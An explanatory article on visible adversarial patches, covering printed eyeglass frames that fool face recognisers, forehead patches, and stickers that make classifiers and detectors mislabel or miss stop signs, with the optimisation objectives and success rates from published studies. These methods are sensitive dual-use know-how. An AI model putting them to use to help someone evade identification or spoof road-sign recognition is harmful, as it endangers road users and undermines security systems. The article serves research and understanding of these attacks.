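# Visible adversarial patches and stickers: cues that people see and disregard but image classifiers count

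## What a visible attack is and why visibility matters

An adversarial example is an input designed so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong but people do not. In image recognition, the input is a picture or a scene in front of a camera, and the error is usually the wrong label. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its taxonomy of such attacks (NIST (2025)), traces the idea to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. In 2013, two research groups independently found a general mathematical method for producing adversarial examples against neural networks, the layered models behind modern image recognition.

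A visible patch is a bounded region of an image or scene that people plainly notice, with a pattern optimised to change a model's output. Most early adversarial examples instead hid the change from people. Attackers typically print the patch as a poster or sticker and place it in the scene, as *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) describes. The best-known cases are patterned eyeglass frames, black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a colourful sticker that makes a classifier label a banana as a toaster, although people who see the sticker still recognise the banana.

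*The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026) found that the best recent vision models matched or exceeded human accuracy in its experiments, so poor recognition in general does not explain these errors. The puzzle is why models that do well on ordinary pictures change their answer because of something people see and disregard.

### From pixels to a label

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel stores three numbers, for red, green and blue, usually between 0 and 255. An image classifier is a program that takes those numbers and returns a name from a fixed list. Inception v3, which several well-known attacks target, takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, so its input is a list of 268,203 numbers. The network passes them through many layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, using weights learned beforehand from labelled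 photographs.

The last layer outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each class. Networks trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, have 1,000 classes and so produce 1,000 logits. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities add up to 1. The classifier reports the class with the highest probability.

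Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so an attack can succeed without removing any of the evidence for the right answer. Suppose a photograph gives "banana" a logit of 9 and "toaster" a logit of 4, with every other class far behind. The difference of 5 makes banana about 148 times as probable as toaster, which gives it a probability of roughly 99%. If something in the picture then raises the toaster logit to 14, the classifier outputs "toaster" at roughly 99%, even though the banana logit is still 9.

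The classification task also treats only one label as true, even though a photograph may contain several items, as Brown, Mané and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). A classifier limited to one label cannot report both a banana and the sticker next to it.

### How an attacker finds the pattern

Any small change to a pixel shifts the output probabilities slightly. The gradient lists, for each input number, the rate at which a chosen score rises or falls as that number increases. Engineers training a model use the same calculation to adjust its weights on fixed pictures, but an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture.

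The simplest way to compute an attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It moves every input number by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports better results from taking many smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. In *LaVAN*, by Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), each step raises the logit of the attacker's chosen label and lowers the logit of the class that currently scores highest. The process stops once the chosen label passes a set probability.

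That wanted label is the target class, and an attack that aims at one is a targeted attack. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong label will do. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit pictures and read the model's outputs. Black-box attacks can still be practical, since NIST notes that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also build the pattern on a different model and rely on it to transfer to the one under attack.

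An attack is universal when one pattern works on many pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such patterns from a set of photographs, taken one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed on a photograph, they computed the smallest addition that would change its label, added it, and trimmed the total back under a fixed limit. The limit allowed no pixel value to change by more than 10, on images whose brightest values average about 250. Even so, a single faint pattern changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on the network. A pattern built on VGG-19 also changed more than half of the labels on each of the five other networks. These attacks were untargeted. A universal patch applies the same idea to a bounded region, so that one patch works on many images and in many positions.

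### A little everywhere or a lot in one place

The faint attacks have the form x′ = x + δ, where x is the original picture and δ is the change, and no entry of δ may exceed a small limit ε. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes can be enough using a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n input numbers and the weights have an average size of m, an attacker who moves each number by ε in the right direction shifts the score by ε × m × n. This shift grows with n, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same however large the picture is.

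Suppose the 268,203 inputs of Inception v3 are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and every weight has an invented size of 0.01. With ε at 0.007, the value Goodfellow and colleagues used in their best-known demonstration, the score moves by almost 19. Random noise of the same strength would typically move it by about 0.04, because the noise's effects on the score mostly cancel out. The attack moves the score much further because its pattern matches the weights, which a viewer cannot see.

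A patch attack leaves most of a picture unchanged and replaces the pixels in the rest. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, write this as x′ = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ δ, where p is a mask with the value 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The new pixels may take any value that a printer or screen can produce.

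*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual measures of visual change, and the two kinds of attack differ sharply on two of them. L0 counts how many pixels differ, and L∞ is the largest difference at any single pixel. A faint perturbation changes nearly every pixel very slightly, while a patch changes few pixels but can change them by any amount. In the toy linear model, both can shift the score by a similar amount. A patch over 2% of the image controls some 5,400 input numbers, and if each can move by half its range on average, the score shifts by about 27. Real networks are not linear, so this shows only that a small area need not have a small influence.

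An attack confined to part of an image is usually visible, but not always. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Deep Neural Networks from Image Boundary*, Alrasheedi and Zhong (2023) changed only a strip around the edge of each image, too faintly to notice easily, and fooled seven networks with an average success rate of 95.2%, though the strip could take up almost a third of the image. *IAP* (2025) also presents a method for making patches invisible. Sharma and colleagues explain that most patches are still conspicuous because, with so few pixels available, each has to change a great deal, and disguising the pattern tends to weaken it.

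An attacker may not mind if people can see the patch, because many systems run with nobody checking each input. Brown and colleagues add that people who do notice a patch may take it for a form of art. An attacker using a printed patch also needs access only to the scene, not to the image file. However, the patch must still work when a camera captures it, which remains difficult. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that existing methods often lose much of their success when the light or the viewing angle changes.

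### The eyesight argument

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) argues that when noise nobody can see changes a network's answer, it is too soon to conclude that people and networks process pictures in radically different ways. The network receives the image file as exact numbers, while a person receives light from a screen through an eye with limited sharpness and sensitivity to contrast. In many versions of the picture in which faint noise turns "panda" into "gibbon", the noise is too small to change any pixel as a monitor displays it, so the person never receives the information that changed the network's answer. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that what matters for the comparison is "processing done by the mind, not the eye".

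The argument has some experimental support. Firestone describes a study by Elsayed and colleagues, who placed a model of the human retina in front of several networks and looked for perturbations that still fooled them. With the retina model in place, the changes needed to make the networks classify a cat as a dog also looked doglike to people. People who saw the altered pictures very briefly tended to call them dogs, so the retina model had removed part of the difference between human and machine vision.

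Zhou and Firestone also set faint perturbations aside for a practical reason, which is that a slight rotation or rescaling usually restores the right label. This reason is weaker because, as Guesmi and colleagues note, some adversarial images still fool classifiers after printing and under different lighting and orientations.

When a patch is visible, limits of the screen or the eye can't explain why a person and a classifier disagree about the image. The viewer can look straight at the pattern for as long as they like. If they still say "banana" while the classifier says "toaster", the explanation has to lie in what each does with the pattern after receiving it. Zhou and Firestone do not take visible attacks as proof of a deep difference. They chose such images for their experiments because they make a fairer test, and they ended up stressing the similarities. Other constraints also remain,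 above all that the machine must choose from a fixed list of labels while the person can say anything.

Later evidence suggests that the limits of eyesight only partly explain why even faint changes affect people less than classifiers. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two versions of the same photograph, each altered towards a different wrong class, and asked them, with no time limit, which looked more like a cat, for example. With changes of at most 2 levels on the 0–255 scale, people picked the version that the attack favoured on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A neural network not used to make the images picked it 85.3% of the time.

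Some of the faint signal does reach people, and it pushes them in the same direction as the network, but far less strongly. Veerabadran and colleagues call the original content of the picture the predominant signal and the added pattern the subordinate one. People's judgements follow the predominant signal almost entirely, unlike the network's. For a pattern of 2 levels out of 255, the limits of human eyesight could still explain part of that gap, but they could hardly explain it for a bright sticker on a table.

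### Noticing, seeing a resemblance, and counting as evidence

A cue is any visible feature that an observer, human or machine, could use to decide what something is. Saying that people "ignore" a cue such as a patch can mean that they don't notice it, don't recognize what it looks like, or don't count it as evidence. For example, a driver may or may not notice a fish-shaped sticker on the bumper of the car ahead. If she notices it, she will probably see that it looks like a fish, but she will not count it as even slight evidence that the thing in front of her is a fish.

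A cue becomes category evidence only at that last step, when the observer counts it for or against a category. Whether the observer counts it also depends on the question. The same sticker may be decent evidence that the car's owner goes fishing or is a Christian. People are selective about what is stuck on a surface and don't dismiss all of it. The word TAXI on a car door, for example, is an excellent reason to think that the car is a taxi.

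Zhou and Firestone distinguish resemblance from evidence. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, and nobody mistakes a snakeskin shoe for a snake or a rubber duck for a live one. An ordinary classifier cannot express this difference. Anything that raises the toaster logit counts towards "toaster", whether it is a toaster, a picture of one or a patch of optimised colour. Because the classifier has no output for "looks like a crossword puzzle but isn't one", Firestone suggests a charitable reading of some strange labels, in which "crossword puzzle" may amount to a judgement that this label fits better than the others.

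That reading works well for the images Firestone had in mind, which are abstract patterns with no real object in them. It works less well for a patch beside a banana, because "banana" is also on the list and people would say it fits the photograph better. The fixed list explains why the classifier cannot give both labels, but not why the patch's label scores higher than "banana".

The distinction also affects what an experiment with people can show. Asking viewers whether a picture contains anything odd tests whether they notice the patch. If the question is which of two labels the patch looks more like, they could answer "toaster" every time without doubting that the object on the table is a banana. To find out whether people treat the patch as evidence of what the object is, an experimenter has to ask them what the object is, with and without the patch, and check whether the patch changes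 their answers, slows them down or makes them less confident.

Writers on these attacks often assume that people disregard them. Alrasheedi and Zhong call visible perturbations conspicuous "but usually ignorable", which is a reasonable guess about human viewers rather than a measurement. Early findings conflict on whether patches carry any category meaning for people. Zhou and Firestone found that people could pick the machine's label more often than chance, while *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) reports agreement close to chance under tighter controls. If people see no resemblance to a toaster in the sticker, they may already differ from the model in which resemblances they pick up, but if they see one and still answer "banana", the difference is in which cues they use to choose a label.

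## Eyeglass frames that change whom a face recogniser sees

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) printed patterned eyeglass frames that made face-recognition networks identify the wearer as someone else. They studied dodging, an untargeted attack in which the wearer wants to be identified as anyone else, and impersonation, a targeted attack in which the wearer wants to be identified as one chosen person, such as the owner of a locked phone.

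The researchers chose glasses because people wear them anyway. A guard watching the camera feed can see the frames and still suspect nothing, and a wearer whom the system fails to recognise can blame the system. The attack therefore depends on people treating the frames as an ordinary accessory.

### Three terms in one objective

Sharif and colleagues first let the attack change every pixel of the face in the image file. It always succeeded, with an average change of only 1.7 colour levels per pixel. But printing and scanning such a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, which would obscure changes that small. Eyeglass frames avoid this problem by putting much larger changes into about 6.5% of the image.

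To find the colours for an impersonation, they looked for the pattern r that minimises

Σ loss(x + r, t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

The first term is the classification loss, which falls as the network becomes more confident that the face belongs to the target t. The sum runs over several photographs x of the wearer, because a pattern fitted to one photograph may fail when the wearer turns or smiles. For dodging, the term uses the wearer's own identity in place of t and changes sign, so minimising it lowers the wearer's score.

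TV stands for total variation and measures how rough the pattern is. For each pixel, the attacker takes the differences from the pixel below and the pixel to the right, squares them, adds the squares and takes the square root. If the differences are 0.3 and 0.4, the pixel contributes 0.5. The total over all pixels is low for smooth patches of colour and high for speckle. Cameras blur sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels, so a speckled pattern could lose its effect once it is printed and photographed. Smooth colours also look more like something a person would wear.

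The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that the printer cannot produce. Sharif and colleagues printed a large palette, photographed it, and reduced the photographed colours to 30 representative ones. A pixel's score is the product of its distances from all 30, so a pixel that exactly matches any of them scores zero. Later attacks on road signs also use a printability term.

The constants κ₁ and κ₂, set to 0.15 and 0.25, balance the three demands. The search starts from frames of a single colour and follows the gradient for up to 300 steps, moving and tilting the frames slightly at each step to allow for glasses shifting on a face. The search took up to about four and a half hours on a laptop.

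### Three wearers and two networks

Sharif and colleagues started with a 39-layer network that other researchers had trained to recognise 2,622 celebrities. It could not recognise anyone who was able to come to the laboratory, so they reused most of its layers in two new networks. One recognised five celebrities and five people from the laboratory. The other recognised 140 celebrities and three of the paper's authors. Both correctly identified the person in about 97% of ordinary test photographs.

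With frames added to the image files, dodging succeeded every time on all three networks. Impersonation succeeded every time on the two new networks and in about 92% of attempts on the original one. The three authors then wore printed frames in front of a camera, in a room without outside windows, and changed pose slightly. The table shows the share of photographs on which each attack worked. The last column includes only impersonations in which the target's probability also passed a threshold (0.85 or 0.90), which an operator might set to keep out impostors.

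| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation target | Impersonation | Above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| 10 people | B | 97% | Wearer C | 88% | 75% |
| 10 people | C | 80% | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

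Dodging was clearly easier than impersonation. Success at impersonation depended heavily on the pairing of wearer and target, and three wearers with six targets are too few to show what makes a pairing easy.

Wearer C needed larger frames, covering 10% of the image, to dodge recognition by the ten-person network. With frames of the usual size, none of his photographs fooled it. Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat any glasses as evidence for C, because he was the only person who wore them in its training photographs. Wearer B's success in impersonating C fits this explanation, though nobody tested it directly. The inference would be sensible when only one of ten people wears glasses, and a person sorting the same photographs might well make it too.

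Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial service, without access to the network's internals. The service returned only its three best guesses with confidence scores. They used a search that repeatedly adjusted 25 candidate pairs of frames, which existed only in the image files. The search achieved all four impersonations they attempted, with an average of between 25 and 134 queries.

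### Frames that pass for a real design

The 2016 frames looked smudged and multicoloured, and it was a guess whether onlookers would accept them. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) replaced the smoothness term with examples of real eyewear. They collected thousands of pictures of glasses and used them to train two networks against each other. A discriminator learned to distinguish real designs from artificial ones, while a generator learned to produce designs that the discriminator classified as real. They then added the face recogniser, with its weights fixed, and trained the generator to fool both. Each update gave realism a quarter of the weight and fooling the recogniser the rest.

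Three authors again wore the resulting glasses, this time while moving their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle. Across four networks, dodging worked on an average of 97% of video frames, compared with 67% for the 2016 method. Impersonation worked on about 68%, compared with 31%. The impersonation figure overstates how well the attack would work for someone who needs to pass for one particular person. When a target proved impossible, the team picked another at random, and in one case they went through four targets.

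The generator could also make frames that worked for people it had not been trained on. After training it on photographs of 100 people, Sharif and colleagues produced ten pairs of glasses, and more than 90% of the remaining people could dodge recognition by wearing at least one of them.

To find out how conspicuous the frames were, the researchers showed 301 people in the United States flat pictures of 30 frame patterns, half of them real designs, and asked which ones an algorithm had made. Participants marked as real 61% of the real designs, 47% of the new adversarial ones, and 30% to 34% of those made with the older method. The best new patterns were judged real as often as typical real designs, but universal frames, which have to work for many faces, were judged real only 38% of the time.

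This study measured whether a pattern looks like something a shop would sell. Participants saw no faces, so we can't conclude from it whether the frames affect whom people think they are looking at.

### What glasses do to human face matching

Glasses affect how people judge the identity of strangers. In *Disguising Superman*, Kramer and Ritchie (2016) showed students pairs of everyday photographs and asked whether each pair showed one person or two. Students could look at each pair for as long as they wanted, and the analysis covered 52 students who recognised few or none of the faces.

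According to the University of York's *Scientists show that a ‘Superman’ disguise could actually work* (2016), accuracy was about 80% when both faces or neither wore glasses, and about 6% lower when only one did. The students also became much more likely to answer "different" when only one face wore glasses. Kramer and Ritchie suggest that the students treated glasses rather like hair colour, as a rough sign that two photographs show two people. Graham and Ritchie likewise found that mismatched eyewear lowers accuracy mainly on pairs showing the same person.

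When two photographs of one person showed the same pair of glasses, the students in Kramer and Ritchie's study matched them 90% of the time, compared with 79% when the glasses differed. The students apparently compared the glasses as well as the faces.

Sunglasses interfere less with recognising familiar faces. In *The effect of face masks and sunglasses on identity and expression recognition*, Noyes, Davis and colleagues (2021) tested 306 people, a third of them selected for exceptional skill with faces. Putting sunglasses on one of the two faces being compared lowered accuracy for strangers by 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the group. For celebrities, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.0%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

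The celebrity result is probably the better comparison for the networks that Sharif and colleagues attacked, which had trained on about 40 photographs of each person. Despite this training, the networks failed almost every time the frames carried the right pattern. People and networks also make different kinds of error. Glasses of any colour make people somewhat more likely to think that two photographs show different people, but there is no sign that they make a stranger look like Carson Daly. Neither of the Sharif papers tested whether people could identify the wearers, so this last point rests on common sense and on experiments with ordinary eyewear.

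### Covering the face or adding a pattern

The frames might work simply by hiding the eye region, which psychologists often consider the most useful part of the face for recognition. The 2019 paper contains a good test of this, because Sharif and colleagues also put ordinary generated frames, with no attack in them, on the test photographs. At first these caused the smaller of two networks based on the VGG design to give the wrong name 8% of the time, and the larger one 27%. The team suspected that some people's training photographs had never included glasses, so they added copies of every training photograph with ordinary frames on it. The error rates fell to 3% and 5%.

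Two networks that used OpenFace, a more compact design, remained more sensitive to ordinary frames, misnaming 14% and 22% of photographs, although the one with the higher rate also misnamed about 14% of photographs without added frames. Ordinary frames did not produce a chosen identity in much more than 1% of attempts on any of the four networks. In the image files, adversarial frames of the same shape, covering the same pixels, succeeded at dodging every time and at impersonation at least 88% of the time. Hiding part of the face therefore explains a small share of the dodging and almost none of the impersonation. Unfamiliarity with glasses can't explain the rest either, because the networks had by then trained on many examples of them.

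The same question arises for the many face recognisers, such as ArcFace and FaceNet, that do not choose a name from a fixed list. They turn each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare two faces by the angle between their embeddings. If the resulting similarity score passes a threshold, the system reports a match. Because it can also report "no match", its errors cannot be excused by a fixed list of labels, as some classifier errors might be.

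Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, measured how merely covering the eyes affects two recognisers of this kind. They digitally added dark sunglasses to good-quality photographs and searched for each person among 575 people of the same sex. The sunglasses lowered the similarity between photographs of the same person about as much as strong blur did, but the wrong person ranked first in at most about 0.5% of searches. Blur and sunglasses together raised this to between 0.9% and 4.5%. A larger collection of faces would produce more errors.

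The clearest separation of covering from pattern comes from a patch worn on the forehead. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, built it with nothing but ArcFace's similarity scores. Their program tried out blurry grey spots in batches of 32, kept whichever one lowered the wearer's similarity to their own photograph the most, and repeated this for thousands of queries. They then compared the finished patch with a grey rectangle that had no optimised pattern and with a piece of another person's forehead. These are the shares of image pairs from a standard collection of faces that each recogniser no longer matched:

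| What covered the forehead | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| Grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% |
| Optimised patch | 80.7% | 86.4% |

The pattern accounts for nearly all of the effect on ArcFace. On FaceNet, however, a stranger's forehead had most of the effect that the optimised patch had. FaceNet seems to be responding more to real facial evidence from the wrong person, which might also confuse a human observer.

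*AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (Claudel, Guo and Xing, 2026) describes a network trained to produce an impersonation patch for any pair of wearer and target. On FaceNet, the patch raised the average similarity to the target from 18% to 48%, while similarity to a random third person rose only from 20% to 22%. Similarity to the wearer's own photographs fell only from 75% to 69%. The patch added something specific to the target and left most of what identified the wearer, much as a sticker can raise a classifier's toaster logit without lowering its banana logit.

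### Where the attack stands

Worn patterns still fooled face recognisers in tests from 2025, though dodging remains much easier than impersonation. Kaznacheev and colleagues had ten people wear the printed forehead patch and walk towards a camera. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames. FaceNet, which was not used to design the patch, misidentified them in 92% to 99%. The researchers did not report the same test with a plain rectangle, so it is unclear how much of the FaceNet figure is due to the pattern. They also say they have not yet tested commercial systems.

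Impersonation is harder, particularly on a model the attacker cannot inspect. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022) reports high success rates for adversarial glasses on the model they were built for, but rates mostly below 20% on other models. Claudel and colleagues report a 27% success rate for their own patches on FaceNet and list 9.1% for adversarial glasses.

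Researchers have moved on to larger items, partly because frames have so little surface area. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, describes patches, stickers and patterned face masks. The masks became practical once the pandemic had made mask-wearing common. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) adds 3D-printed textures and projected light to the list, and notes that the newer physical attacks often need special equipment or a design tailored to one person.

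Whether the frames work also depends on the type of camera. Some face recognisers use near-infrared light, which removes much of the colour information that a printed pattern relies on. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) reports that attacks designed for visible light transfer poorly to these systems. Researchers have made printed glasses that do fool them, but the frames are conspicuous in ordinary light.

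## Black and white stickers on a stop sign

Sharif and colleagues tested their glasses indoors, where the light and the distance to the camera hardly changed. Road signs are a harder target because a passing car's camera records them from many distances and angles and in all weathers. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tried to make a pattern that would work despite those changes. They stuck a few black and white rectangles on a real stop sign, and a classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign, although a person would still see a red octagon with the word STOP on it.

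### Designing the stickers

The method, which they called Robust Physical Perturbations, searches for the change δ that minimises

λ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + average over x of J(f(x + T(M · δ)), y*)

M is a mask of ones and zeros that confines the change to the stickers. An attacker needs this restriction because they can't alter the trees and buildings behind a sign. The first term measures the size of the masked change, and λ sets how heavily to penalise it. NPS penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, as it did in the eyeglass attack.

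The third term makes the pattern work from a moving car. J is a classification loss, like the one in the eyeglass attack, for the classifier f and the target class y*, here Speed Limit 45. The attacker averages it over many pictures x of the same sign. Eykholt and colleagues photographed the sign at different distances and angles and in different light. They then simulated other conditions by cropping the pictures at random, changing their brightness and distorting them geometrically. They included real photographs because simulations alone might miss some physical effects. The function T fits the stickers to each picture, so if the sign is tilted, the stickers tilt with it.

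Because the search averages the loss across viewpoints, it selects a pattern that works fairly well from all of them rather than one that works very well from only one. For example, a pattern with a loss of 0.1 from straight ahead and 2.9 from the side averages 1.5, which is worse than a pattern with a loss of 0.8 from both.

The team noticed that the position of the stickers affected the results, so they used the optimiser to choose that too. They first used a mask that covered the whole sign and penalised the changes with the L1 norm, which adds up their absolute values. This penalty tends to push small changes to zero and leave a few large ones, which mark the places where the classifier is most sensitive. They then drew a mask over those places and recomputed the colours with the L2 norm, which uses squared changes and does not favour such a sparse pattern.

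They shaped the masks to look like vandalism. One version spelled LOVE and HATE, and another looked like abstract art. They reasoned that people expect graffiti on signs and ignore it, so the stickers would "hide in the human psyche". This guess about drivers is plausible, but they did not test it on anyone.

### A stop sign labelled as a speed limit

The researchers mainly attacked LISA-CNN, a small classifier with three convolutional layers, which scan the picture for local patterns, and a final layer that combines the results. They trained it on the 17 most common signs in a collection of US road signs, and it labelled 91% of test pictures correctly. They trained a second classifier, GTSRB-CNN, on German signs, with US stop signs in place of the German ones, and it labelled 95.7% correctly.

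For the laboratory tests, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For the drive-by tests, they mounted a phone on a car, started filming about 250 feet from the sign and approached at up to 20 mph. They cropped every tenth frame to the sign and classified it. LISA-CNN labelled the unaltered stop sign correctly every time. The table shows how often each classifier gave the altered sign the attacker's chosen label.

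| Change to the sign | Classifier | Target class | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster of a faded stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| LOVE and HATE stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | – |
| Abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

The 100% success rate for abstract stickers includes some close results. From 15 feet, straight on, LISA-CNN gave the speed limit a probability of 79% and "stop" 5%. But from 5 feet away and 45 degrees to the side, the probabilities were 37% and 31%, so the stickers only just outweighed the rest of the sign. The LOVE and HATE stickers failed in five positions, all within 10 feet.

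The method also worked on Inception v3, a much larger network. Inception labelled a microwave oven with one sticker on it as a phone in nine of ten photographs, and a coffee mug with a sticker on it as a cash machine in ten of fourteen.

Eykholt and colleagues did not report results for stickers of the same shape without an optimised pattern, a comparison like the one Sharif and colleagues later made with ordinary glasses. Etim and Szefer (2025) offer some evidence in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*. They edited plain black or white rectangles into three Street View pictures of a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign, and tried every position that fitted on all three. LISA-CNN had labelled the original pictures correctly, but for most types of sticker they found one position that made it mislabel all three signs, usually as a pedestrian crossing.

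LISA-CNN therefore makes mistakes even when the stickers have no special pattern. However, the most effective black rectangle measured 40% by 50% of the sign's size, and a sticker that large may hide the parts of the sign that the classifier needs. The result is also based on only three pictures. Still, it suggests that part of what Eykholt and colleagues found was the fragility of one small classifier, though it doesn't explain how they got the particular label they wanted.

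### The dispute over detectors

A car's camera captures whole scenes rather than cropped pictures of signs, so the car needs a detector, which draws boxes around the objects in a scene and labels each box. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the Eykholt team's pictures and videos. Both detectors found every altered stop sign in the pictures. In the videos, they found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues gave no percentages because they considered the effect too strong to need statistics.

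They thought the cropping explained the difference. Cropping a picture closely to the sign and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so the stickers had faced less variation than the drive-by tests suggested. A detector places its boxes less accurately, so the pattern would land in a different part of the box each time. LISA-CNN also received only 32 by 32 pixels, while each YOLO prediction drew on at least 64 by 64, so an attacker would probably have to change more pixels. A detector can also use the sign's surroundings.

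Eykholt and colleagues tested part of this objection by cropping the pictures at random while keeping most of the sign in view. LISA-CNN then gave a wrong label about 90% of the time, and the target label about 70% of the time. The cropping weakened the attack, but less than the objection suggests.

Lu and colleagues also had a theoretical reason for doubt. If a classifier does well on ordinary test pictures, adversarial examples must be rare among such pictures, so they found it puzzling that one pattern could stay adversarial across a range of distances and viewing angles. The network's errors would have to match the changes in a sign's appearance as a car approaches. They thought a simpler explanation was that the cropping had removed this variation.

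The experiment by Lu and colleagues could not settle whether detectors are safe from physical patterns. The Eykholt team had optimised the stickers against two classifiers, not YOLO, so the failure to fool YOLO showed only that these particular stickers did not transfer. Lu and colleagues accepted this. They claimed that nobody had yet produced a physical pattern that fooled a detector, and called finding one, or proving that none exists, an important problem.

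The Eykholt team announced such a pattern within months, in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017). In *ShapeShifter* (2018), Chen, Cornelius and colleagues objected that the note did not reveal the algorithm and included only a video filmed indoors at short range. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues then published the method and measured the results in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018).

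The attack targeted YOLO v2, a detector that divides a scene into 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 1,805 in total. One confident box is enough for a detection, so the attack repeatedly lowers the highest stop-sign probability among the boxes until every box is below the detection threshold. At each step, it also moves the sign to a random place in the scene and rotates it, to address the problem of shifting boxes that Lu and colleagues had raised.

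The team filmed the signs while approaching from 30 feet. The table gives the share of video frames in which each detector missed the stop sign. The team designed the patterns using only YOLO v2, so the second row shows how well they transfer to a detector they were not designed for.

| Detector | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 63.5% |
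| Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

They reported no figures for an unaltered sign in the same settings, so some of the misses may have had other causes. They also noticed that the attack failed in poor light, at sharp angles and from far away, when the camera recorded only the sign's shape, general colour and lettering. Without the stickers' fine detail, YOLO relied mostly on the features people use, and it detected the sign.

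Chen and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN directly and supplied the missing comparison by placing a real stop sign next to a printed adversarial one. As they drove towards the signs through a car park, the detector found the real one in every frame. It recognised one adversarial sign as a stop sign in only 1 of 405 frames, labelled it "person" in 190 and found nothing in the other 214. It never recognised a second sign, designed to be detected as a sports ball, as a stop sign in 445 frames. These patterns worked much less well on most other detectors, though one sign that fooled Faster R-CNN also fooled a closely related detector in 14 of 15 photographs.

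Lu and colleagues were therefore right about the stickers they tested, but the wider doubt was mistaken, because one printed pattern can keep fooling a detector as the camera approaches.

### What a person could see in the altered signs

When Chen and colleagues let the program change the whole sign, patterns strong enough to survive printing made the sign hard for people to recognise. They then limited the changes to the red area, which let them use stronger patterns while keeping the white STOP lettering easy to read.

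They remark that the sports-ball sign looks as if someone had painted a baseball or tennis ball in one corner, whereas the "person" sign has no recognisable human features. A person may well see the ball and would still call the object a stop sign, so the ball is a cue that people could recognise but wouldn't count towards the category, like the fish on the car bumper. With the "person" sign, people and the detector differ at an earlier step, because the detector picks up a resemblance that people don't. These are the researchers' own impressions, and they did not show the signs to a panel of viewers.

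Chen and colleagues chose four unusual stop signs from a standard photograph collection, including signs with stickers or graffiti, one in another language and one that the weather had partly covered. The detector recognised three of them with 99% confidence and the fourth with 64%. Four hand-picked examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that a detector can still recognise a sign with clutter on it when nobody has designed the clutter to prevent that.

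### Tests on commercial cars

Few researchers had tried these attacks on cars that people can buy. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They did not say which models they tested, but listed five candidates from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai. Two of the cars recognised stop signs, three recognised speed limits, and one recognised both.

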